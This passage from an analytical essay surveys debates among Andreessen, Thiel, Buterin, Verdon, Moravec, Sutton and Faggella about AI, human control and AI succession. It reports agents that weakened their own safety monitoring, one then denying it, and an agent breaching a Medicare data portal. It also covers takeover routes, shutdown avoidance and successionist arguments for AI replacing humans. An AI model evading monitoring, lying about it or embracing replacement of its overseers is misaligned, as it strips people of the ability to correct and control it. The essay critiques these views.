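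Andreessen writes in his manifesto that technology's ultimate mission is "to advance life both on Earth and in the stars", and Verdon could agree even if the life he had in mind was machines. But Andreessen also writes "All the machines work for us", which is hard to read that way. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, includes Andreessen in a survey of technology leaders who look beyond the human species. Yet the ambition Wright finds in the manifesto is for humanity to become master of the cosmos, which would require humanity to survive.

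### Peter Thiel's hesitation

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a powerful Silicon Valley investor, is harder to classify. Like Andreessen, he thinks technological progress has been too slow since about 1970. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, reports Thiel's claim that Andreessen rejected this view when they debated it in 2013 and has since moved towards it. Despite this shared complaint, the two men talk about the human body very differently.

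In June 2025, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Thiel and brought up people in AI who hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine. "I think you would prefer the human race to endure, right?" Douthat asked. Thiel hesitated and said he didn't know. When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel replied that many other questions were implicit in this one. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel said yes, but added that he would also like "us to radically solve these problems".

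The main problem Thiel had in mind was death. Heer reports that Thiel went on to hope technology would fulfil Christianity's promise of eternal life, and Wright quotes him as wanting people to be able to "change your mind and change your whole body".

Thiel's pause is weak evidence for Heer's conclusion that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species. Douthat had just been talking about successors and mergers, so by "endure" he could have meant that people should go on existing or that they should stay much as they are, and Thiel had some reason to want to know which. Still, most people who wanted humans to survive would have said so first and raised the complications afterwards. Thiel said so only after a second question.

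In his later remarks, he sounds like a transhumanist who uses Christian vocabulary. He wants people to survive and technology to thoroughly alter their bodies and minds, and he does not seem to mind how little they would then resemble people today. Andreessen's manifesto has a section called "Becoming Technological Supermen", but that section mostly recommends technical education, practical skills and leading teams.

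### The claim that AI has no goals

Andreessen's confidence that people will stay in charge does not fit easily with his view of intelligence. He writes in the manifesto that smart societies outperform less smart ones on almost every measure, and that humans are "the apex predator". He also wants to drive intelligence "to infinity", largely by building machines. If humans dominate other animals because they are the most intelligent, a far more intelligent machine might take their place.

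Andreessen avoids this conclusion by denying that machines want anything. In the June essay he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", a mistake about what sort of thing AI is. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, it has no goals, "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Fortune (2023) quoted him the same month calling AI just a "technical development", though perhaps the most powerful one ever.

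Even if Andreessen is right that present AI has no goals of its own, that leaves open whether human survival matters more than the growth of intelligence. A successionist could accept everything he says about present AI and add that machines should take over as soon as they do have goals of their own. Andreessen's fondness for people suggests that he would object, but his account of AI contains no argument against such a takeover.

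Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, criticizes the sentence about AI not being alive for how many questionable assumptions it contains. The most obvious is that only living things can have goals. A chess program is not alive and presumably has no feelings about winning, but anyone who plays it as if it weren't trying to win will lose. Something can also kill without wanting to, as smallpox did when it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

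Training, like evolution, can produce something like a drive to keep going. Developers train AI systems to finish tasks, and a system that has been switched off cannot finish one. A system could therefore learn to avoid interruption even though nobody gave it a wish to live. Knowing that a particular system runs on code does not show whether it has learned this, so finding out requires testing it.

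Jacobs notices that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when he describes it as a tutor, but treats it as only code when he discusses its dangers. Andreessen could fairly reply that a tutor who never snaps at a child is patient in the way the child needs, whatever is or isn't going on inside. But he would then have to judge goals by behaviour too, and accept that a machine that acts determined is determined.

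Andreessen spends much of his answer to the extinction question on the people who worry about it. He thinks some of them are paid to be pessimists and others belong to an apocalyptic cult. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm profits if AI companies do well. Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, objects that calling people a cult does not answer their question.

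His complaint about evidence is better. He asks what testable hypothesis the worriers have, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was getting close. They had few good answers in 2023. One testable hypothesis is that AI systems given a routine task will sometimes work against their operators' controls.

### When a tool acts on its own

By 2026, companies were using AI agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In October, ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported that agents at the company had twice treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Earlier in the year, one of its agents had breached a portal for Australian Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia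 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In both incidents, OpenAI tried and failed to keep AI "controlled by people," as Andreessen describes it, though neither suggests that an AI wanted to harm anyone. Someone who is sure that AI can only ever be a tool has no reason to plan for such failures getting worse. They also cannot use that view to decide how much freedom to give an agent, or what to do if people cannot get control back.

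Andreessen's best reply would be that these were faulty products. When a toaster catches fire, engineers look for the fault, the manufacturer pays for the damage and customers buy a different toaster, all without considering whether the toaster has goals. Talking about an AI's goals can even make it harder to hold a company responsible, because the company would much rather tell a court that its agent made a decision than that it sold a defective product. On this view, it is right to treat AI agents as tools too, because doing so keeps responsibility on the people who build and use them.

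This reply is strong as long as people can find the fault and switch the machine off. Unlike a faulty toaster, an agent that weakens its own monitoring makes the fault harder to find, whether or not it has goals in any deep sense. The reply could also conflict with Andreessen's demand that his opponents make falsifiable claims. If he counted everything an agent did against its operator's wishes as a malfunction, no evidence could count against his own claim that AI has no goals.

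On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm, a16z, reissued a conversation between Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) about the manifesto. Four days later it reissued its *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary presenting fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced. The choice of material suggests that the firm had not changed its mind since 2023.

Both recordings predate that year's incidents and Elon Musk's October 2026 post about humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The tool view still implies an answer to Musk, that a machine without goals would have nothing to do with power once it had it. When a United Nations panel recommended the precautionary principle to the AI industry in September 2026, Wright guessed that Andreessen would have "scoffed". That is a safe guess, since Andreessen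 lists the principle among his enemies, but it reveals little about what he would do if an AI escaped human control.

Andreessen has never thought people will make every decision themselves. In the manifesto, he accepts the criticism that machines already make decisions for people, but says the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it. In the June essay, he predicts that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world" and fears that a small group of activists and officials will write its rules.

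He also writes that people "will always be the masters of technology". He means this as a prediction, but he plainly wants it too. Someone who shared that wish but no longer accepted the toaster comparison would have a reason to develop first the technologies that help people stay in control. Buterin has based his programme on that priority.

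## d/acc writers: humans should survive and stay in charge

Buterin replied to Andreessen's manifesto a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that companies maximising profit will not automatically find the right direction.

Buterin takes the harm from delay seriously. He points to life expectancy, which rose so much over the last century that the gains far exceed the losses from both world wars. He complains that in bioethics, 20 deaths in a failed medical experiment count as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from delayed treatments as a statistic. But he thinks people had to work for the gains. He credits the ozone layer's recovery to governments agreeing to protect it, and the improvement in solar panels to decades of deliberate funding, rather than crediting a "techno-capital machine" for either.

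Buterin sets AI apart from other inventions because it is a new kind of mind, which could overtake people and become "the new apex species on the planet". He compares this with humans surpassing monkeys, or multicellular life surpassing single cells. He argues that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave survivors somewhere, but a superintelligence that turned against people might leave none. It might turn against them because they occupy a planet full of resources and could get in the way of almost any goal. Buterin calls this speculative, but thinks it has survived enough scrutiny to be worth worrying about.

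### Why he does not want humans to be pets

Buterin asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort for about 400 years alongside AIs called Minds. Buterin objects that the Minds are completely in charge. The human characters run errands for them, and he concludes that the humans are pets.

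Buterin doubts that humans could keep giving orders to their computers, as the crew do in *Star Trek*. The captain thinks more slowly than the ship's computer and knows less, so a civilisation that let its computers decide would outperform one that didn't. The computers might also persuade humans to free them. Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, with plenty of time to persuade the child to sign a release. He thinks the slave would probably succeed.

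Andreessen could object that a computer, unlike the slave, doesn't want to be free. That would answer the story about the child but not the point about competition. A captain who gets better results whenever she follows the computer's advice will eventually follow it every time, whether or not the computer wants anything.

Of the five things that could survive, Buterin cares about the people now alive and the species. He also wants humans to stay in control, which is why he rejects the Culture even though both survive there. He is less attached to the body, since he hopes people will eventually link their brains to computers and perhaps upload themselves.

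Some of his reasons for wanting people in control are practical. He credits individuals in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars and letting the Berlin Wall open, and fears that a robot army would carry out a drunk dictator's orders that same night. He also thinks AI is more likely to stay in line with human values if people have a say at each step of its work. These reasons would no longer apply if the machines were wise and kind, as Banks's Minds mostly are, so his objection to the Culture must rest on a belief that it matters in itself for people to run their own lives. Buterin (2025) came closer to stating this in *d/acc*. He wants people to be free from interference, including by "superintelligent bots", and to have the knowledge and resources to shape their own destinies.

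Buterin quotes Gavin Leech's critique of the Culture. Leech includes the line "the humans need to be needed" but doubts that many people need this enough to give up the comforts. He is probably right, since plenty of people enjoy retirement. But retired people can still vote, sue and choose where to live. Buterin's complaint about pets conflates being needed with being in control. His case is more convincing when it concerns control, because people can be glad to stop working and still want a veto.

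People could also give up control without anyone taking it. In their 2026 conversation, Buterin and colleagues discussed the danger of relying too much on automated systems and of living on "autopilot". Hunter and Sam, d/acc supporters who host In The Clouds' *d/acc One Year Later*, say their podcast is about how to preserve human agency while embracing technological progress.

### Making defence easier than attack

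Buterin is almost as afraid of rule by a few people as of rule by machines. He noted in 2023 that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, oppress a whole country. Transport has already removed much of the limit that distance placed on dictators, and AI could remove the limit on how many people they can watch.

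He therefore distrusts plans to make AI safe by giving one body a monopoly on it. In nine small polls across three platforms, he asked his followers and others whether they would rather see advanced AI monopolised by one of three candidates or delayed for everyone by ten years. Respondents preferred delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. The polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, but they do suggest that people can oppose a monopoly on AI together even when they disagree about who should run it.

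Buterin proposes making defence easier instead. Switzerland has kept its referendums and weak central government partly because its mountains are hard to invade, while the Eurasian steppe was easy to attack and fell to conquerors. When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may never step down. Technology that makes people safer on their own therefore also removes an excuse for ruling them. Buterin values human control, and this reasoning leads him to a list of things to build.

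The list covers four areas, including physical resilience, computer security and judging shared information. He wants communities to be able to live without long supply chains, because he expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and initial radiation. For computer security, he favours hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as their citizenship, without revealing anything else. To help people judge shared information, he likes Community Notes, X's system for showing a correction only when users who normally disagree both find it helpful.

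Vitalik Buterin has put the most effort into biology, through a fund called Balvi. He wants cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open-source instructions. In his 2025 essay, he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because 60 percent of people wear a mask when their pocket air tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Suppose filtered air has already cut that number from five to two. If 60 percent of infected people then infect nobody, it falls to 0.8. These precautions are voluntary, and the filters work equally well whether a virus comes from a bat, a terrorist or an AI.

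Buterin admits that some technologies serve both attack and defence, and that the classification can depend on the time horizon. Software that finds security flaws, for example, helps whoever runs it first. He compares the distinction to "freedom", which is a useful idea even though people argue about its edges. That seems fair for air filters, which are clearly defensive. But AI is the most important technology in this debate, and most of it is hard to classify as attack or defence.

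In 2023 Buterin told e/acc readers that d/acc was a more selective "subspecies" of their own philosophy. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist and writer Nielsen (2023) admired Buterin's essay for combining ideas that people often think are in tension. The essay does this partly by describing e/acc as an appreciation of technology's benefits, which leaves out that e/acc's founders are indifferent to whether the beneficiaries are human. Unlike Verdon, many people with "e/acc" in their profiles could become d/acc without changing their values.

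### Liability and a pause button

AI safety researchers told Buterin that his programme would be fine if superintelligence were fifty years away, but that it might be only six years away. In his 2025 essay, he responds by considering what rules he would support if the risk were high and only about five years were left.

His first choice is legal liability. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, and making them pay for harm would push them towards AI that checks back with a person. He wants developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that human pilots wear in Japanese cartoons, and to avoid creating "self-sustaining intelligent life". Since many users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would also consider holding liable the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment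 that an AI hacks and uses to do catastrophic harm. A hospital or laboratory that might have to pay for an attack would have a reason to secure its computers beforehand.

Liability should work well for moderate disasters, because there would still be companies to sue and courts to hear the cases. It is much weaker against extinction, because a developer who expects either to get rich or to die has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Buterin concedes that liability also does nothing about militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

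If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. When he wrote, the computing power behind the largest AI models was roughly quadrupling every year. At that rate, cutting it to a tenth would undo about 20 months of growth, and cutting it to a hundredth about 40. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

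One version of the scheme would put a trusted chip in new industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer laptops. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would authorize every machine in the world, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's data centres while leaving another's running, or quietly exempt an army.

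Because all three signatures are necessary, an AI that wanted to keep the machines running would have to steal or forge all three, and any one of the signing bodies could stop the machines by withholding its signature. That is sensible for an emergency stop, but it means a single dishonest or incompetent body could also shut down the machines, along with any hospitals and power grids that had come to depend on them. Anyone who had hidden even 2 percent of the world's industrial chips from the scheme would own nearly all the industrial computing power still in use during the pause. Buterin proposes random inspections to deal with cheating, but they would need to be very good at finding hidden chips.

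Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported one critic's objection that the cut was naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. As *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* points out, the most advanced AI depends on specialised chips from a handful of companies, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. This is a practical advantage for the scheme, but an awkward one for a believer in decentralisation, because it depends on the industry being so concentrated.

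### The 2026 debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated on an a16z crypto podcast on 25 March 2026, and the parent firm, a16z, re-released the recording on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of a16z crypto, and Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs, also took part. The central question, according to the programme's description, is whether anyone can steer acceleration at all.

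According to Coinlive, Buterin said he was not against artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do most things a person can), but that it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable.

His numbers are consistent with caring about the people now alive. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, a very generous assumption, about 240 million people, or 3 percent of the world's population, would die during a four-year delay. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than three percentage points. After a 400-year delay, everyone now alive would be dead anyway. Someone who cared only about the species could wait that long without much regret, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for about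 300,000 years.

Buterin was less sure that humanity could choose the eight-year path. Verdon has also doubted that people can stop progress, so they disagree less about what is feasible than the "versus" in the title suggests. They do disagree about whether this is bad news. The programme sums up e/acc as the view that "progress is the only path forward", and Buterin had written in 2025 that "the only way out is forward", but he thinks some kinds of progress leave people behind. He complained in the debate that some people were creating advanced technology while others in the same city were homeless, and argued that more computing power would not speed up progress that involves people and respects their circumstances.

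The participants also discussed how humans could stay relevant, autonomous agents, and artificial life. Buterin and Verdon have published conflicting views on self-sustaining AI, such as an agent that pays for its own servers and answers to nobody. Buterin wants liability rules that would discourage such AI because he thinks it carries the greatest risk of going rogue, while Verdon is at peace with the prospect.

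Buterin and Verdon both fear a world government armed with superintelligence, and both want open-source AI in many hands. Buterin worries that an international consortium set up to build superintelligence would turn into such a government. Verdon thinks distributing AI widely would keep people reasonably safe, but Buterin thinks it could still end with humans as pets.

### Whether defence would hold against a superintelligence

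In his 2025 essay, Buterin describes three ways an AI could take over the world, and his programme has a defence against each. The AI could hack computers, create a "super-plague", or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another.

The list contains only the attacks that people have thought of. A much more capable opponent could find others, just as a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how. Buterin's examples of technology repairing its own damage are smog and the ozone layer, and in both cases people had decades to notice the problem and respond. Those examples offer little reassurance if the first serious mistake kills everyone and leaves no second chance.

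Some defences can still work against a more intelligent attacker. Buterin wants wider use of formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. This is only sometimes possible, but if the proof is correct, greater intelligence does not help an attacker make the program violate its specification. The attacker would have to exploit something the specification left out, such as an employee who knows the password. Good defences would therefore make a takeover harder and slower, which could be decisive against an early superintelligence that was only somewhat better than people.

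Buterin does not claim that d/acc's defences would hold forever. He wrote in 2023 that somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and that no group of humans "using tools with their hands" could stand up to it. In 2025 he called liability and the pause button stopgaps, since a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. The pause is supposed to give people time to build defences, which would then give them time to join with their machines. If people can't do that, or would not still be themselves afterwards, d/acc only postpones the problem of superintelligence.

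### Whether competition would push people aside

Buterin is more doubtful than Verdon that rival AIs would keep one another in check. He draws on the experience of Ethereum, whose developers have tried for years to stop any one program from running most of the network. They cut the share of the leading program, Prysm, from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only through constant effort. He expects superintelligent AIs to be harder to balance, because the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead, and people would be too weak to restore the balance. He adds that even if the balance held, humans would still have no more control than pets do.

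Much of this also counts against the decentralised world he wants, where thousands of companies and governments would decide for themselves how much to leave to AI. By his own argument about *Star Trek*, those that left more to it would outperform the rest. He also argues against slowing technology down, on the grounds that whoever cheats most gets ahead. If that is a reason to expect a slowdown to fail, it is also a reason to doubt a plan to build mecha suits while competitors build agents that need no pilot. Those competitors could win by offering lower prices, without hacking anything or releasing a plague, so his defences against attacks wouldn't stop them.

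Buterin argues that liability would make unsupervised agents more expensive, so competition would favour them less. He does not expect markets alone to solve the problem and would accept government intervention to prevent a worse loss of freedom later. He also hopes people closely linked to their machines could keep up with machines that work alone.

Buterin's liking for Switzerland suggests another answer. A community that nobody can conquer doesn't have to be as productive as its neighbours, so good defences might let people choose to stay in charge and accept being poorer for it. But defences don't stop richer outsiders from buying land. Switzerland uses laws for that, restricting the sale of homes to foreigners living abroad. People who wanted to keep land and electricity in an economy full of AI buyers would need similar laws, and would need to keep control of the governments enforcing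 them. Liability rules also depend on governments, and agents could move to a country without such rules. An international agreement might prevent this, but it would require some of the central authority that Buterin wants to avoid.

### Why humans in particular

The programme rests on a belief that humanity is good. Buterin ends his 2023 essay by calling humans "the brightest star", the only thing we know of that sometimes makes an earnest effort to care about what is good. To people who think the planet would be better off without humans, he replies, "compared to what?" Cats don't give up mice on moral grounds, and the Sun will make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years. If earthly life survives beyond that, he writes, it will be thanks to human technology.

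This argument works well against those people, since nature without humans could not save life from the Sun. It works less well against someone who wants to replace humans with something better. Humans would not be the brightest star next to an AI that cared about the good more steadily than they do. Such an AI might exist, and it might never have built a factory farm, which Buterin considers the greatest moral catastrophe humans can be blamed for today. His argument about freedom is a better reply, because people keep the right to run their own lives even when someone else is wiser.

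## Open posthumanists: AI as humanity's rightful successor

Open posthumanists doubt that this right extends to the long-term future. They see AI as humanity's descendant and think people should be pleased if it outgrows them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this case in the 1980s.

### Moravec's mind children

In *Human Culture*, a paper for a workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos, Moravec (1987) described a "genetic takeover" that had already begun. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had coined the phrase for his theory that the first things to copy themselves on Earth were clay crystals. He proposed that molecules like DNA began as the crystals' helpers and eventually replaced them. Moravec thought culture was now doing the same to DNA.

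In *Mind Children*, published the following year, Moravec points out that people keep more and more of what they know outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. So far, culture has needed human bodies to survive. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he expects culture to pass "directly from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery".

Hans Moravec found the prospect of robots succeeding humanity cheering. In a 1995 Wired interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that by 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. But he said the robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes adults extinct. He also thought robots were more likely than our biological children to resurrect us. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*,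 he told Dike Blair that he saw "no alternative but retirement", and that the trick was to handle it gracefully.

Moravec is right that being outlived by one's children isn't tragic. But parents would die anyway, and their human children continue the species. Neither is true of a species that gives way to robots, unless "us" already means more than human beings, which is the point in dispute. "Retirement" is also a euphemism, because retired people live on savings or on pensions that younger people have agreed to pay, and the robots have made no such agreement.

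The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes Moravec as an example of technology that now aims at "the elimination of human beings". That description is unfair to his motives, since he thought people had something worth passing on, but it fits the outcome of his plan if the robots don't resurrect people.

The economist Robin Hanson also compares AIs to children. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he complains that people who insist on "totally aligned" AI want it enslaved or mind-controlled forever. He also thinks AI is unlikely to turn murderous soon, partly because its makers monitor and test it so often. These positions are in tension, because the monitoring he relies on for safety is a mild form of the control he objects to.

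### Sutton's prediction

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him about succession in September 2025, he gave a four-part argument that it is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how the world should be run.
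2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that there will be a succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. The first of his four steps describes the present, while the other three and the conclusion are predictions. None of them implies that the result would be good. Patel accepted the whole argument but disagreed with Sutton about almost everything that matters for policy.

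Patel may have conceded too much. Succession is inevitable only if humanity continues to lack a unified view and people who disagree about most things cannot agree on this one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in 1972, but both signed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, so Sutton could cite the same case. It suggests that disunity makes a ban hard to enforce, but not that succession is inevitable.

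The fourth step depends on what intelligence is. Sutton uses the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Money and power help with nearly any goal, so something very good at achieving goals would tend to collect them. But the ability to achieve goals also depends on legal rights, allies and armies, and the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it. The step is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is very large, as it is between people and chimpanzees, so it is strongest if the third step is also true.

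The conclusion is also milder than Sutton's reputation suggests. Someone who hated the idea of rule by machines could accept the conclusion and hope that augmented humans end up in charge instead.

### Why Sutton welcomes it

Sutton gave separate reasons for thinking positively about succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he said building an intelligent machine would mean they had succeeded. He then asked Patel to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to things it has designed.

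The last stage matters to Sutton because living things are only replicators. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how its intelligence works. If people design an intelligence, they will understand it and can change it, and it can then design others. Sutton thinks "we should be proud" of starting this.

Present AI does not fit the description very well. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers automatically, then study it to find out what it has learned, so by Sutton's own test they are still making intelligence without understanding it. Patel made a similar point when he worried about giving power to "entities we don't fully understand". Sutton considers today's language models a dead end, but a machine trained by the method he prefers, learning from its own experience, would also learn things that nobody designed.

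A stage also isn't better just because it comes later. A major transition can give the species it wipes out no reason for pride, as with the extinction of the dinosaurs.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) recalls believing something similar. He now rejects the view but presents the case for it fairly. He starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's division of life into three kinds. Genes more or less fix what Life 1.0, such as a tree, can do. Life 2.0, mainly people, can also learn. Life 3.0 would be machines that can redesign their own hardware as well. Shapiro calls this model "entirely unassailable" empirically, because no law of science or engineering keeps humans superior to machines.

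He is right about that, but the numbering implies that a difference is an improvement. A mind that can rewrite all of itself can also rewrite whatever made it valuable. Sutton recognizes this danger. He told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn, then absorb viruses or hidden goals along with what they had learned, and that "you can lose your mind this way".

Sutton feels that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship is not much of a reason to hand over power, since Nazis were human and nobody would want to give power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world anyway, and that its present state is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, so even a Russian who was fed up with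 the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change to expect.

Sutton's best argument is about modesty. He thinks people should not feel entitled to the future because they were here first, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants. People who disagree about the far future might well fight less if they concentrated on their own families and goals. But someone who builds a machine that will outrank everyone is also deciding how the future evolves, and affects far more people than someone who only objects.

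Sutton was blunter in an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, where he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents don't need one because a badly behaved child can't kill everyone in town, and police and courts can step in once the child is old enough to be dangerous. When the essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", which doesn't address most people's reason for objecting to being killed.

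### Faggella's worthy successor

Moravec wrote of "a worthy successor" in his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, later made the phrase a standard for AI to meet. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports his view that the purpose of developing AI should be to create such a successor. To be worthy in Faggella's sense, an AI must be more intelligent than people, have experiences and moral value of its own, and extend them beyond anything people could manage.

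He explained why in September 2025, at a symposium he organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and reported on it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine, he thinks people should let it. He sees no reason to tie all moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

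Faggella also uses "potentia", Spinoza's term for a thing's power to act. As Shapiro understands him, potentia is something like the spark of life, and people have a duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. On this view, humanity's job is to keep the spark going, and it would fail at that job if it lasted for ever by preventing anything better.

The torch is a poor image for replacement, because lighting one torch from another does not put the first one out. If consciousness is precious, that is a reason to want conscious AI to exist alongside people, as long as there are enough resources for both. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* would love an engineered forest with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes to exist, but does not want it to replace every other forest. To justify replacement, Faggella needs a further premise,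 for example that humans would use resources a successor could use better. Plenty of people would reject that premise even if they accepted everything he says about the flame.

Brad Carson, a former congressman, said at the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that work on American AI policy, though Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. She found that some guests were transhumanists who hoped to keep a much-altered humanity going, while others wanted descendants that left humanity behind.

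Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told her that AI should work out how to merge with humans and that people should then "take it off the leash". He expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if no humans survived, because the AIs had been trained on human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. That reasoning would also imply that books left behind after human extinction would preserve much of the human spirit.

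The symposium showed that some people who work in the industry hold these views and will say so in private. It could not show how many do, because Faggella had invited the guests and, as Carson's presence shows, not all of them agreed.

### Any successor, or only a good one

Almost nobody says that every machine would be an acceptable successor. The company researcher on the balcony comes close, since any language model trained on human writing would meet his condition. Others set much stricter conditions. The astronomer Martin Rees requires consciousness in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's interview series The Trajectory. According to the episode's description, he says that losing our species would be less of a tragedy than wasting the chance to seed a more diverse future.

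The blogger Scott Alexander adds to the list in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals, and he isn't sure whether a vast number of copies of GPT working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He also cares about art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI with almost any goal would pursue some of these. Even a machine that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics to make them better, though it would have no such reason to write music.

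These conditions concern what the successor is like, but people also disagree about how it should be allowed to take over. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs might matter as much as humans from an impartial point of view, but that killing the people now alive would still be a moral disaster. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Faggella as a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction. According to Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Michael Druggan also wanted a worthy successor, but wrote that if it took people's bodies apart to build data centres, we should "accept that fate". Druggan worked at Elon Musk's company xAI, and Musk fired him after he wrote this.

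In *After The Humans Are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that the best outcome, for humans and for the rest of life on Earth, would be to develop intelligent machines and then "usher in our own extinction". By contrast, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They would consider an AI successor only if something like an incurable virus was about to wipe out humanity, so their view is not successionism in Dietrich's sense.

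All these conditions protect people only if someone can check beforehand whether an AI meets them, and can stop it if it doesn't. There is no accepted test for consciousness, and an AI that has already taken over could refuse to take one. If Sutton is right that nobody can prevent succession, the conditions only describe how their supporters hope it will turn out.

### Torres's objection to the word

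In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that journalists' use of the term makes replacement by AI look like the only way people in Silicon Valley want *Homo sapiens* to end. Torres says many of them reject that and want posthumans who are "extensions of us". They hope to merge with machines, upload their minds and spread through the universe themselves. They would be as unhappy as anyone if an unrelated AI displaced humanity.

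Some people do hold the view Torres describes. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, is comfortable with humanity's descendants differing from us as we differ from chimps. She rejects something more like a world in which chimps raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over. Since the llamas are kind and nobody suffers, her objection must be about descent.

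The word also doesn't cover Peter Thiel, who wants humanity to survive in a much-altered form. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes him on the transformation he wants. If fully carried out, it might leave no *Homo sapiens*, though Thiel himself would presumably survive it.

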